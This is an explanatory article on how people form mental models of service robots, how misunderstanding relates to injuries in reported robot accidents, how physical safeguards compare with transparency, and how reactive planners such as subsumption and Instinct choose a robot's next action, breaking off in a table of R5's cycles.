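# Transparency and reactive planning in service robots: how people understand a robot's behaviour and why it matters for safety

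## What does it mean for a service robot to be transparent?

Service robots do useful tasks for people outside industrial production, for example in homes, hospitals, shops and streets. Some are also social robots, designed to interact with people through speech, gesture or other social signals. Most people around these robots have had no training with them and work out what a robot is doing by watching it. Transparency is the degree to which people can find out what a robot is doing, why, and what it can and cannot do. Roboticists study transparency because people who misunderstand a robot may get in its way, refuse to use it, or rely on it for something it cannot do.

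### Service robots and the people who meet them

ISO 8373, the international vocabulary standard for robotics, defines service robots a little more broadly. Its 2021 edition includes any robot "that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment" and drops an older clause that excluded industrial automation, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics*. The federation, which represents the robotics industry, distinguishes consumer robots, which are meant for laypeople, from professional ones, such as street delivery robots and cleaning robots for public places, which need a trained operator.

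Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, and almost 34.2 million consumer robots, according to a federation press release that LiveNews.co.nz republished as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true totals are presumably higher. Most of the consumer robots are for household use. Full-size humanoids are still rare, with about 7,000 sold in 2025. Many need a remote human operator, so a person watching one may be seeing the operator's decisions.

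Transport robots are the largest group of professional service robots, with 117,500 sold. Some work only in warehouses, but others share corridors with patients. *Meet Turbo Teddy* (Plasencia, 2026) describes one that fetches medicines at a children's hospital in Tampa, Florida. Moscow hospitals that use delivery robots trained their staff. In *Роботы-доставщики помогают московским врачам уделять больше времени пациентам*, from the city news agency Агентство «Москва», project manager Sergei Runov says the team is now making delivery status clearer to them. Pedestrians get no training and did not choose to deal with a robot. McClure (2026) complains in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* that the robots they meet too often break the rules of the road or the sidewalk.

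Care and companion robots work even closer to people. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Stretch 4, a wheeled robot in the home of Brenda and Brian Marquis in Durham, New Hampshire. Several times a day it rolls into their living room and prompts Brian, who has dementia, to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. South Korean authorities give companion devices to older people who live alone. One is Hyodol, a soft talking doll, and its maker says about 14,500 are in use, according to Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). A doll that works by talking is a marginal robot under the ISO definition, which requires a machine that moves itself or handles things, but it is clearly a social machine.

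So having a trained operator does little to ensure that the people near a robot understand it. In the federation's classification of transport robots, a supplier can assume that everyone in the robot's working area knows how to behave around it if the public has no access. Where visitors or pedestrians may cross its path, the robot has to cope with unsafe behaviour from people who know nothing about it (researchers call them naive observers), for instance by slowing down or stopping.

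### Mental models

To deal with a service robot, a person needs some idea of how it works. They use this idea, called a mental model, to explain what the robot has just done and predict what it will do next. A mental model can be wrong and still useful. Someone who thinks a robot vacuum cleaner "gets tired" will predict its return to the charger quite well, but will misunderstand why it stops when hair clogs the brush.

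Few people can build such a model from a robot's engineering, because they can't see it. They borrow instead from things that already move with a purpose, mostly people and animals. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) notes that people very easily attribute thoughts, intentions, beliefs and emotions to robots. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) cites the psychologist Bertram Malle's argument that people expect explanations of a machine's behaviour in the terms they use for human behaviour. People also compare robots to animals. The Tampa robot rolls through the halls, but its public image is of a dog playing fetch. Brenda Marquis, whose second service dog had died, first wrote to the University of New Hampshire to ask about robotic dogs, and many older adults in that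 laboratory's focus groups preferred pet-like designs.

What people compare a robot to depends a good deal on how it looks. *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* (2023), a review of 71 papers, reports that users generally derive their mental model of a robot from its physical attributes. It cites work by Powers and Kiesler in which head shape and voice pitch affected how sociable and knowledgeable people thought a robot was. The review also relays a recommendation to avoid humanlike robots, because people transfer their knowledge of human abilities to them.

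Aaron Edsinger, chief executive of the company that makes Stretch, also says that a humanoid shape sets expectations very high, which is why he sells a robot that some people liken to a coat rack. He has a commercial interest in this view. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist behind the New Hampshire trial, told the Associated Press that "the look doesn't matter", but she seems to have meant that people come to accept a plain robot in the home. Edsinger and the review are probably right that a robot's shape affects how accurately people judge its abilities.

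### What a transparent robot reveals

Researchers broadly agree that transparency should give people better mental models, but they disagree on what the word covers. Only 22 of the 71 papers in *A Literature Survey* defined the concept they were studying.

Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, define transparency as a mechanism that exposes a robot's decision making. They reached this definition after finding narrower ideas inadequate. One, from the UK Principles of Robotics, is that a robot's machine nature should be plain to its users. Theodorou and colleagues object that a manual on a website might satisfy this, leaving the user to find, read and understand it. Other researchers had equated transparency with reporting a system's reliability or alerting users to unexpected behaviour. Those reports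 matter only when something may be going wrong, and an alert depends on the robot's software detecting the fault, which nobody can guarantee.

On their account the user should be able to ask, during ordinary operation, for an accurate picture of:

- the robot's capabilities, and how reliable it is
- its goals and its progress towards them
- what its sensors are picking up
- any unexpected events.

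The answer has to be one that people can follow. This means leaving out some detail, because a robot can make decisions faster than a person can tell one event from the next.

The definition fits Brenda Marquis better than it fits a pedestrian, because it is written for an end user who has some way of asking, which a pedestrian doesn't. For a pedestrian, a delivery robot's transparency depends entirely on what its movement, lights, sounds and markings convey unprompted.

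Exposing information also does not guarantee that people understand it. Theodorou and colleagues cite a study by Tullio and others in which people without a technical background neither understood nor remembered sensor-level information, though they could grasp basic ideas about machine learning. A screen full of distance readings would therefore inform few people other than the developer. For this reason, *A Literature Survey* treats transparency as a property of the system and understanding as the result designers hope for in the user. Only 24 of the 71 papers it covers measured understanding, so a claim that a design made a robot "transparent" is often weak evidence of what people learned from it.

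Transparency also has a broader sense. Mazzola and colleagues distinguish transparency in use, which means that people understand the robot's actions as they happen, from information transparency, which means disclosing how the system works. Disclosure can cover lasting facts about the robot's abilities and limits, as well as what happens to the data it collects.

Hyodol shows why the broader sense is needed. Kim Ji-hee, who heads the company, told AFP that voice recordings stay in-house to train the doll's chatbot. Users agree beforehand that welfare workers may receive certain recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain. Neither watching the doll nor having a perfect live view of its decision making would reveal this. The live view would, however, reveal that when the doll tells a returning user it has waited for her all day, it is using a line from a script that Kim wrote.

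### One robot and one cup

An example helps to distinguish several related terms. Suppose a wheeled robot with an arm takes a cup of tea from a kitchen counter and heads towards a table where a visitor, Ana, is sitting. The sink is slightly to the left of the table, so the two are in nearly the same direction from the counter.

The robot is transparent to the extent that Ana can find out that it is bringing her the tea, that it slowed down because its sensors detected her foot, and that it cannot sense whether the tea is hot.

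An explanation is one message that helps her do so. If the robot stops halfway and a synthetic voice announces that a chair is in the way, Ana has an explanation of one event but may still know nothing about the robot's limits. Wallkötter and colleagues define explainability as the ability to provide information about inner workings through social cues, so that an observer can infer how or why the robot behaves as it does. They also found that papers using words such as "transparency" or "understandability" gave compatible definitions, so the boundary between these terms is partly a convention.

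The convention is still useful because explanations can be false. If the robot's voice gives the chair as the cause when the real cause was a slipping grip, Ana's mental model becomes less accurate. Mazzola and colleagues worry that explanations from large language models can be convincing without reflecting the process that produced the behaviour. They reserve another term, interpretability, for access to the inner workings of the AI model, such as the features of a camera image that led it to detect a chair.

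Predictability is how well a robot's behaviour matches the expectations of someone who knows its goal. Legibility is how quickly and confidently someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the behaviour. Ana asked for the tea, so a straight path to the table is predictable to her. Ben has just walked in and doesn't know whether the cup is going to the table or the sink, and the straight path leaves him guessing for most of the way. An early swing to the right, away from the sink, would show Ben that the cup is going to the table, but it would leave Ana wondering about the detour. Mazzola and colleagues take this distinction from a 2013 paper by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, which also defines both properties mathematically.

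A robot can do well on either measure and still be opaque. After a week of tea at four o'clock, Ana may be able to predict the robot's whole trip without knowing what governs it. If it then turns back one afternoon at a patch of sunlight on the floor, she won't be able to explain why. Conversely, a screen may list every decision correctly while the robot's arm still makes people flinch.

Verification differs from transparency because it shows that a robot behaves correctly whether or not anyone understands it. Engineers write down a requirement, such as a speed limit when a person is less than a metre away, then check the control system against it by mathematical proof, simulation or physical trials. Unlike trials, which cover only the cases tested, a proof covers every case its assumptions allow.

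A thoroughly verified robot may therefore still baffle Ana, and she may understand a transparent one well enough to see that it is about to put the cup down beyond the edge of the table. Verification and transparency do support each other. Theodorou and colleagues expect developers to find bugs by watching a robot's decisions live, much as programmers step through ordinary software. But verification cannot replace transparency in a kitchen, because it often relies on assumptions about what the people nearby will do. If Ana mistakes a pause for the end of the delivery and reaches for the cup while the arm is still active, her action may fall outside the conditions the engineers checked.

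### Three levels of information

If Ana can take in only a few facts at a time, designers need a way to sort what a robot might reveal. Jessie Chen and colleagues supplied one, the situation-awareness model of agent transparency. Situation awareness is the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's term for a person's grasp of what is going on around them. She divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Wallkötter and colleagues report that Chen's group treats transparency as the descriptive quality of an interface and asks how it serves an operator at each level.

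For the robot in the kitchen, the first level is what it is doing (it is carrying a cup to the table and has stopped), the second is why (a chair is blocking the gap), and the third is what its software predicts (if the chair moves, the cup will arrive in about ten seconds). Each addition changes what Ana can sensibly do. If she knows only that the robot has stopped, she might get up and take the cup. If she also knows why, she can move the chair. If she knows the prediction too, she knows to keep her hands clear afterwards because the arm will move again.

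The model suits an operator with a screen better than it suits Ben in the doorway, who has only the robot's body and voice to interpret. It also describes the current task, so permanent facts about the robot, such as its inability to sense heat, have to be explained separately. The robot can provide a forecast only if its software computes one. A robot that plans its whole route and sequence of movements before it sets off can display that plan, but one that chooses just its next action, many times a second, stores no sequence of later steps. A designer who wants such a robot to tell Ana what comes next has to get the forecast from somewhere else.

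## How can misunderstanding a robot lead to harm?

A wrong mental model of a robot leads to injury only if a person acts on it, or fails to act because of it, and the robot then hurts someone before any safeguard stops it. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, warn that such a model puts people at risk of deceiving themselves or coming to harm. But their experiments measured understanding, so evidence for the link to injury has to come mainly from accidents. That evidence is weak because police, companies and journalists record what the robot did but seldom ask what the injured person expected it to do.

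### Misjudging the next movement

Most simply, a person can get hurt by wrongly predicting where a robot will go. They may step into a space they expect to stay empty, and the robot will hit them if it moves there and cannot stop in time. Reversing is an obvious hazard because a wheeled robot can back up without first turning round.

Trudy Perez, aged 73, was working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University in autumn 2023 when a Starship delivery robot crossed in front of her. She walked behind it, and it reversed and knocked her to the ground, according to the lawsuit described in KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). She says she suffered a spinal fracture. Her lawyers say the robot "suddenly changed direction" but don't say where she expected it to go, and the court has yet to test their account. She may have misjudged its movement, since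 a vehicle that has just crossed your path usually keeps going, but this is a guess.

The person controlling a robot may also misjudge its movement. On 12 November 2025, a kindergarten class visiting a science museum in Xiangyang, China, stood around a humanoid robot made by Unitree. According to an injured girl's mother, who described the museum's surveillance video in 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a staff member steered the robot towards the children. It took two steps forward and swung its leg round, and its foot hit the five-year-old in the mouth. She lost four milk teeth, two of them during later treatment.

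A museum representative told the newspaper that the operator had failed to judge the safe distance and had operated the robot wrongly. If so, the operator's misjudgement of the robot's reach was a cause of the injury, although "operated wrongly" could also mean a slip of the hand. The mother disputes that this is the full explanation, pointing out that the museum had no barrier or warning line and nobody watching the children, and that nobody has shown her the operator's training records. The girl stood still, so there is no reason to think that her beliefs about the robot contributed.

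OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, attributes the injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior". The museum's account, which involves a human operator, is more specific and comes from people closer to the event. The difference matters because showing the robot's own decisions more clearly would do little to prevent an operator's error.

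### Crediting a robot with abilities it lacks

Someone who believes a robot can see, recognise or feel something may drop a precaution they would otherwise take. For example, a parent who assumes a security robot detects toddlers has less reason to hold their child's hand. The belief can cause harm only when the robot is in a situation its sensors don't cover.

People overrate robots. Wortham and colleagues asked people to watch R5, a small tracked robot that searches for humans, and to describe what it was doing. Some of the descriptions were wildly inaccurate, and many credited the robot with far more complex aims and abilities than it had. R5 finds people with a passive infrared sensor, which responds to heat. It then moves and flashes coloured lights to encourage the person to walk around in front of it, because movement keeps triggering the sensor. A large dog might also trigger it.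 An observer who took the lights as a sign that R5 had recognised them would be badly wrong, though nobody was harmed in these experiments.

The best-known possible case of harm involves the K5, a security robot made by Knightscope that is five feet tall and weighs 300 pounds (136 kg). On 7 July 2016, one was patrolling a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, as the Teng family walked by with their 16-month-old son a few steps ahead. CNN's *300-pound mall robot runs over toddler* (2016) reports his mother's account that the robot drove straight into him, struck his head, knocked him down and ran over his right foot. Knightscope said instead that the robot veered left to avoid the boy, that he ran backwards into it, and that it stopped, in a statement reprinted in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016). His mother replied that he couldn't run backwards.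 He had a scrape and some swelling, and X-rays showed no broken bones.

We can only guess whether the family overestimated the robot. Tiffany Teng, the mother, told CNN that it carried no sign warning people away and that it "looks just like R2D2, it's attractive", which suggests that its friendly shape may have made it seem safe to approach. But she did not say that she had expected it to detect her son, and at 16 months he was too young to understand laser sensors. There is better evidence of a gap between the robot's advertised and actual abilities. Knightscope said the K5's nearly 30 sensors could detect its surroundings from less than an inch away to over 300 feet. In the same statement, the company said that the sensors had registered no vibration alert and that the motors had not faulted as they would on meeting an obstacle. A parent who had read the specifications would probably have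 trusted the robot more.

An impressive performance can have the same effect. In June 2026, a humanoid doing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang hit a boy in the abdomen with a spinning kick. In *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, a report for the Asia Business Daily, Lim (2026) writes that the boy had leaned in close, and that such robots can perform elaborate programmed movements but are still poor at noticing and avoiding sudden changes around them. A spectator could easily assume that a machine able to do a spinning kick can also see who is standing next to it. It is unknown whether the boy or his parents assumed this, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* records that nobody has established the exact cause of the kick. Relying on a robot beyond its real abilities is called overtrust, and experiments can provide more direct evidence of it than accidents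 can.

### Failing to notice that something is wrong

People can also easily mistake a faulty robot's behaviour for normal and leave it running, because the same behaviour often has several causes. R5 stops moving when it "sleeps" to save its battery. It also stops when its motors draw too much current, for instance because it has jammed, and then it signals for help and waits. Someone who thinks it is sleeping will not come to help. This hardly matters in a small pen, but R5's builders suggest using such a robot to search collapsed buildings, where the same mistake could leave a survivor undiscovered.

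Perez's accident may include a failure of this kind. University police wrote that the robot knocked her down, drove away moments later, and then reversed a second time. An attorney interviewed by KYMA said that Arizona law requires a human operator to monitor delivery robots remotely. If somebody was watching, they may not have realised that the robot had hit a person, or they may have been unable to intervene in time. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

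A person who sees that a robot is causing harm also needs to know how to stop it. Teng saw at once that the K5 had hit her son. She told CNN that she pushed against it with all her strength, without effect, until her husband pulled the boy out. By her account, not knowing how to stop the robot prolonged the accident but did not cause it. Knightscope, however, claimed that the robot had already stopped.

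In other cases, misunderstanding plays no obvious part. A Unitree H1 humanoid thrashed about during a test in China in 2025 and knocked over the computer controlling it, according to OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), another machine-written entry. The engineers had to cut the power to stop it. They can hardly have mistaken this for normal operation, but they needed a way to stop the robot that did not depend on the computer.

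### Misleading a vulnerable user about what the machine is

A user may mistake a robot's nature and come to believe that it misses them, understands them or will look after them. They may then confide in it, spend money on it or let it take the place of human company. Under the UK's Principles of Robotics, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users. Hyodol's scripted line about having waited all day is a mild example. Most owners presumably take it as a pleasantry, but someone with dementia may believe it.

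Documented cases of harm from emotional dependence on robots are harder to find than documented collisions, partly because dependence develops slowly and produces no accident report. China is preparing rules to limit "excessive emotional accompaniment" by humanoid robots and to stop them from inducing emotional dependence, according to Hoje Macau's *Pequim prepara limites ao “acompanhamento emocional excessivo” de robôs humanoides* (2026). The draft rules reflect officials' concern but are not evidence that users have been harmed.

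People can also be frightened because they don't know what they are looking at. In November 2026 a hospital in Nanjing removed a guide robot that resembled a woman with long black hair. One visitor complained online of nearly fainting from shock, Electronic Times reports in *“귀신인 줄 알고 기절할 뻔”* (2026). Momentary confusion about what the figure was probably contributed, but its odd posture may also have alarmed people who knew it was a robot. In Macau an elderly woman needed hospital treatment after a Unitree robot frightened her, according to Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic*, though it is unclear what she thought it was.

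### Making contact harmless

A rival approach is to accept that bystanders will misunderstand robots and try to make their mistakes harmless. Engineers limit the robot's speed and force, keep it away from people, and give people a way to stop it.

Speed matters because a moving robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 136 kg K5 travelling at 1 mph, its typical speed according to Knightscope, has about 14 joules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as a 1.4 kg weight dropped from one metre has when it lands. At 2 mph, the robot would have four times as much. A slower robot also gives everyone more time to react.

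Keeping a safe distance requires sensors that measure the gap to the nearest person, and a controller that slows or stops the robot before the gap closes. In simplified form:

required gap = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + a margin for sensor error

A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second might take 0.2 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake, travelling about 8 cm while braking. If a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the gap between them must be about one metre, plus the margin. For a child running at 3 metres per second, it must be about 1.7 metres. The calculation therefore depends on an assumption about how people behave, though not on whether they understand the robot.

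Limiting a robot's force can reduce injuries when it still hits someone. Engineers can restrict the motors' torque, pad hard surfaces and build joints that give way when they meet resistance. The limit has to suit the people around the robot. Lim puts the force of a kick from Unitree's G1 at about 100 newtons, the weight of a 10 kg object, and reports expert warnings that this could cause a young child severe pain or damage internal organs.

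An emergency stop is simple on a stable wheeled robot, which stands still, but a humanoid that loses power may fall over. Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, which presumably leaves it less far to fall. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, jokingly describes the movement as cowering. A stranger who mistakes this protective crouch for a breakdown may walk over to help.

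The K5 accident is also a test of this approach. The robot was slow and the boy's injuries were minor, which counts in favour of speed limits. But speed limits do not address a robot's weight. The K5 weighed 136 kg, and according to the boy's mother, one of its wheels rolled over his foot. The company said the sensors never registered the contact as a collision.

### Do physical safeguards make understanding unnecessary?

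What bystanders believe about a robot would matter much less if engineers could make every contact harmless. The argument is strongest for children and spectators, many of whom cannot use an explanation in time. The girl in Xiangyang was standing still when the robot kicked her. After another demonstration, an online commenter quoted by Asianet Newsable said a child had seen the robot's arm coming but could not get away. In Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path and knocked over an elderly person in the front row who could not dodge it, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). A barrier would probably have protected all three people, but a better explanation of what the robot was doing probably would not have.

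TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show, and HK's LegCo discussion* (2026) reports that some commentators called for buffer zones around robot performances after the kick in Xinjiang. Some operators already take such precautions. An amusement park manager, whom 中国新闻周刊 calls by the pseudonym Huang Nan, said their park posts an operator and a safety attendant at every show and clears the crowd before any large movement. Huang also said the industry has no common standard, so such measures depend on each operator's goodwill. When robots kick and dance in front of an audience, it makes sense to keep people out of reach rather than rely on them to understand the robot's behaviour.

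The argument is weaker when a robot has to work within reach of people. A care robot can't be fenced off from someone it has to hand a cup to, and it would move very slowly along a hospital corridor if it stopped whenever someone came within a metre.

Even a robot with strict limits on its motors can hurt someone by falling. A G1 weighs around 35 kg, so if it topples and its centre of mass drops by half a metre, it releases about 170 joules, more than ten times the energy of the slowly rolling K5. A person who knows that a humanoid may fall when it loses power can stand clear.

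The robot's load can be dangerous too. In the earlier example, limiting the force of the robot's arm would not stop it from tipping hot tea into Ana's lap. A blade can cut with very little force because its edge concentrates that force on a tiny area. Knowing what the robot is about to do is Ana's best protection against hazards like these.

Physical safeguards also don't prevent harm caused by a robot's failure to act. A robot standing motionless in a hallway satisfies every limit on speed and force. Suppose the robot in Brian Marquis's home failed one day to remind him to drink, and his wife assumed it had reminded him. He would go without water, and no collision sensor would detect a problem. A family that wrongly believed a robot would notice a fall might visit less often, and find an injured relative hours later. These examples are hypothetical, but they follow directly from giving robots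 tasks that people depend on.

Some harm involves no contact between the victim and the robot, so padding the robot would not prevent it. On 26 October 2026 a Starship delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A city bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot and standing passengers fell. The transport company said that up to nine people were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Starship said the robot misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. The reported cause is the robot's error, and it is only a guess that the driver expected it to wait. A clear sign that the robot was about to cross might have given the driver more time to brake gently, but reading the traffic light correctly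 could also have prevented the injuries.

An emergency stop is only useful if someone understands the robot well enough to decide when to use it. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. An attendant who stopped it at every odd movement would make it useless, so they need to distinguish a harmless wobble from the start of an accident, which is hard without knowing what the robot is trying to do. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports a related argument by Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something earlier in its decision-making has already gone wrong. Cass uses this to argue for better learning from failures, which is close to what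 his company sells, but it is also a reason to let attendants see the earlier error while they still have time to act on it.

Physical safeguards should therefore come first wherever a robot might strike someone, especially a child. Transparency is more useful against harms that those safeguards miss, and for the people who have to operate the safeguards. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most of the work concerned physical safety. His other three areas were cybersecurity and software robustness, standards and regulation, and ethical and societal questions. He did not make people's understanding of the robot a separate area, although he notes that trust and perceived safety also shape how safe a robot is.

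This imbalance does not prove that researchers have the wrong priorities, since a review of engineering frameworks will naturally find a lot of engineering, and most of the injuries above came from a blow or a fall. But the accident reports leave out what people believed, so we can't use them to judge whether those priorities are right. Investigators could easily improve the reports by asking everyone involved what they had expected the robot to do next.

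## How does a reactive planner choose a robot's next action?

A reactive planner chooses only the next action, many times a second, using the robot's current sensor readings and a stored set of priorities. A deliberative planner works out a whole sequence of actions before the robot starts. Roboticists turned to reactive planning after deliberative planning failed in places where things change quickly. Many robots now use both.

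### Sense, model, plan, act

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most researchers expected a robot to sense its surroundings, build a model of them, plan how to reach its goal and only then act. *Instinct* (Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson, 2019) gives Shakey, a robot from the research institute SRI, as the best-known example. A tea-carrying robot of this type would map the kitchen, plan a list of steps (drive to the counter, grasp the cup, drive to the table, let go) and carry them out in order, much as a computer runs a program.

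But the kitchen may change while the robot is planning. If planning takes five seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second can cover eight metres, and the plan may lead the robot straight into them. The robot's model is also incomplete because it can't see the whole kitchen from where it starts. And if one step goes wrong, the later ones may no longer make sense. A robot whose grip slips at the counter will still drive to the table and try to put down an object it isn't holding. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, calls one version of this problem "running researcher syndrome", because somebody has to chase the robot and press its emergency stop after it takes a wrong turn.

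A faster computer would reduce the delay. Gat accepts that the original scheme could work with a planner fast enough for its surroundings, but found in 1998 that nobody could build one for realistic settings. Computers are far faster now, so this objection to deliberative planning is weaker. But speed doesn't correct a wrong model, and a robot that never checks the results of its steps will still try to put down a cup that is missing.

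Gat thinks the name "reactive planning" is self-contradictory and caught on only because planning was so dominant at the time. A reactive "plan" is a stored structure of priorities and conditions, not a list of future steps. A person usually writes it in advance, and it stays more or less fixed while the robot runs.

### Subsumption

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) proposed building a robot's control system in layers, from the bottom up, which Brooks called a subsumption architecture. The lowest layer only avoids contact with objects. The next makes the robot wander, and the one above that makes it explore by heading for distant places that look reachable. Engineers debug each layer thoroughly before adding another, and then leave it unchanged. A higher layer takes control by replacing a signal on its way into a lower one, or by blocking a signal on its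 way out. If the higher layer produces nothing in time, the lower layers keep running.

The lower layers need no map of the room. One of Brooks's modules treats every point the sonar detects as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, so an obstacle half a metre away pushes four times as hard as one at a metre. The module adds these pushes to a pull in the robot's intended direction, and the robot follows the total. If Ana steps in its way, the total changes with the next sonar reading and the robot swerves without having to revise a plan.

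Subsumption robots were soon moving around laboratories quickly and without collisions. But Wortham and colleagues point out that these robots could respond only to what was happening at that moment, and could not stay on one goal or carry out a complex sequence of actions. Suppose the tea robot is at the table with its gripper around a cup. It should let go if it is delivering tea, but hold on if it is clearing up. The sensor readings are identical in both cases, so the robot needs some record of which task it is doing.

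According to Gat, when Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone tried subsumption, they found that two situations could look almost the same to the robot but call for different behaviour. They also found that the upper layers interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could mean redesigning the whole controller. Herbert, the most ambitious subsumption robot of the period, was supposed to fetch soda cans from offices, but Gat knew of no record that it had ever done so flawlessly. Gat was promoting a rival design, but he concedes that Herbert's task was much harder than those of more reliable robots. Later versions of subsumption added timers and other internal memory, so they no longer reacted only to their sensors.

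### POSH and Instinct

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson designed POSH (parallel-rooted, ordered, slip-stack hierarchical), a planner that keeps the constant checking of sensors but adds an explicit structure for priorities and unfinished tasks. It draws on studies of how animals choose between activities such as feeding and fleeing. Instinct is a later version for cheap processors. It controls R5, the small tracked robot that searches for humans, and can hold a plan of up to 255 elements in 8 kilobytes of memory.

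An Instinct plan has five main types of element:

- The drive collection is the root of the plan. It contains all the drives and gives control to one of them in each cycle.
- A drive is a top-level goal, such as keeping the battery charged. It has a priority, a releaser (the sensor conditions that make it eligible to run), a link to the plan beneath it and a limit on how often it may run.
- A competence is a small reactive plan for reaching one goal. Each of its steps has a priority, a precondition and a maximum number of retries.
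- An action pattern is a short, fixed series of actions with no sensor checks in between, rather like a reflex. Wortham and colleagues' example is an agent that always shouts and raises its hand on touching something hot.
- An action runs a piece of code that does something physical, such as stopping the motors. It can carry a number, for instance how many degrees to turn.

Each action returns "success", "fail" or "in progress". The "in progress" value lets the planner run quickly, because it doesn't have to wait for an action to finish. A quarter turn may take the robot two seconds, but the planner starts the turn, receives "in progress" and runs again a fraction of a second later, when a more urgent drive may need the motors.

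A competence can produce a sequence of actions without storing one. For the tea robot, it might look like this, with the highest priority at the top:

1. If the cup is on the table, finish.
2. If the robot is holding the cup and is at the table, put the cup down.
3. If the robot is holding the cup, drive to the table.
4. If the robot is at the counter, grasp the cup.
5. Otherwise, drive to the counter.

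In each cycle the planner follows the highest line whose condition is true. A robot that starts in the hall matches only line 5. Once it reaches the counter it matches line 4, and then lines 3, 2 and 1 in turn. If the cup slips as the robot lifts it, "holding the cup" becomes false and the robot tries to grasp it again, up to the retry limit. If the cup falls halfway to the table, the robot follows line 5 back to an empty counter, because the designer forgot to write a line for cups on the floor.

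In Wortham and colleagues' experiments, R5's planner generally ran eight cycles a second. In simplified form, a cycle works like this:

```
for each drive, from highest current priority to lowest:
    if the drive is due to run and its releaser is true:
        if it has a stored step whose conditions still hold:
            go to that step
        else:
            start from the top of the drive's plan
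        follow the plan down to an action and run it
        if the action returns "in progress", store this step
        if it returns "success", store the next step
        if it returns "fail", clear the stored step
        end the cycle
```

Each drive has its own stored step, so the robot can interrupt one task for something more urgent and then resume where it left off, provided the conditions still hold. Starting from that step also means the processor doesn't have to search the whole plan. In POSH as Bryson first described it, though, a drive went back to the top when a competence or action pattern ended and rechecked every decision on the way down. The "slip-stack" in the name means that a step replaces its parent in the drive's memory, so unfinished tasks don't pile up.

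### Does a robot need to attend to everything at once?

A planner that gives control to one drive at a time ignores much of what is going on. Several researchers, including Brooks, thought that a truly reactive system must keep every part of its intelligence active and sampling the environment. In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson tested this view in a simulated world that Tyrrell had built to compare ways of choosing actions.

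The program controlled a small animal that had to find food and water, escape predators, avoid other hazards, groom itself, get home to sleep and find mates. Its score was the number of times it mated in its lifetime. Tyrrell's best system weighed all these needs in parallel and could choose compromises, actions that served several needs at once. Bryson's system made no such compromises and still outperformed Tyrrell's.

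This was a simulation, and Bryson had designed the winning system. But Tyrrell had designed both the test and the strongest competitor, so the comparison is less likely to have been rigged in Bryson's favour. A POSH planner rechecks the releasers of the more urgent drives in every cycle, so the information it ignores is mostly relevant only to less urgent ones.

### R5's six drives

Wortham and colleagues describe R5's plan in enough detail for a reader to follow its choices by hand. They list the drives in the order below, from highest priority to lowest, but Sleep's priority starts very low and climbs until the robot has slept. The priority numbers in the last column are invented.

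| Drive | Releaser | What R5 does | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | It is close to an obstacle and isn't busy confirming a human | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery | Starts at 0 and rises |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits | 50 |
| Moving So Look | It is moving but its head isn't scanning | Starts scanning for obstacles | 40 |
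| Detect Human | It has moved far enough since last confirming a human, an obstacle is close ahead and the heat sensor is triggered | Moves and flashes coloured lights | 30 |
| Emergency Avoid | A corner sensor detects an obstacle | Reverses a little and turns towards the clearer side | 20 |
| Roam | It isn't asleep | Drives around, steering away from obstacles | 10 |

The releaser for Sleep keeps R5 from shutting down in the middle of an open floor, where someone might trip over it.

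The next table shows eight of R5's cycles from a run of just over two minutes. The sensor values are invented. Sleep gains one point of priority every ten seconds, "close" means within 50 cm, and the motor limit is 2 amps. The head keeps scanning once it has started, and by 60 seconds R5 has travelled far enough for Detect Human to run.

| Time (seconds) | Sensor values (invented) | Drives released, with priority | Winner |
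|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standing still, obstacle 200 cm ahead | Roam 10 | Roam: starts driving |
| 0.125 | Moving, head still, obstacle 200 cm ahead | Moving So Look 40, Roam 10 | Moving So Look: starts scanning |
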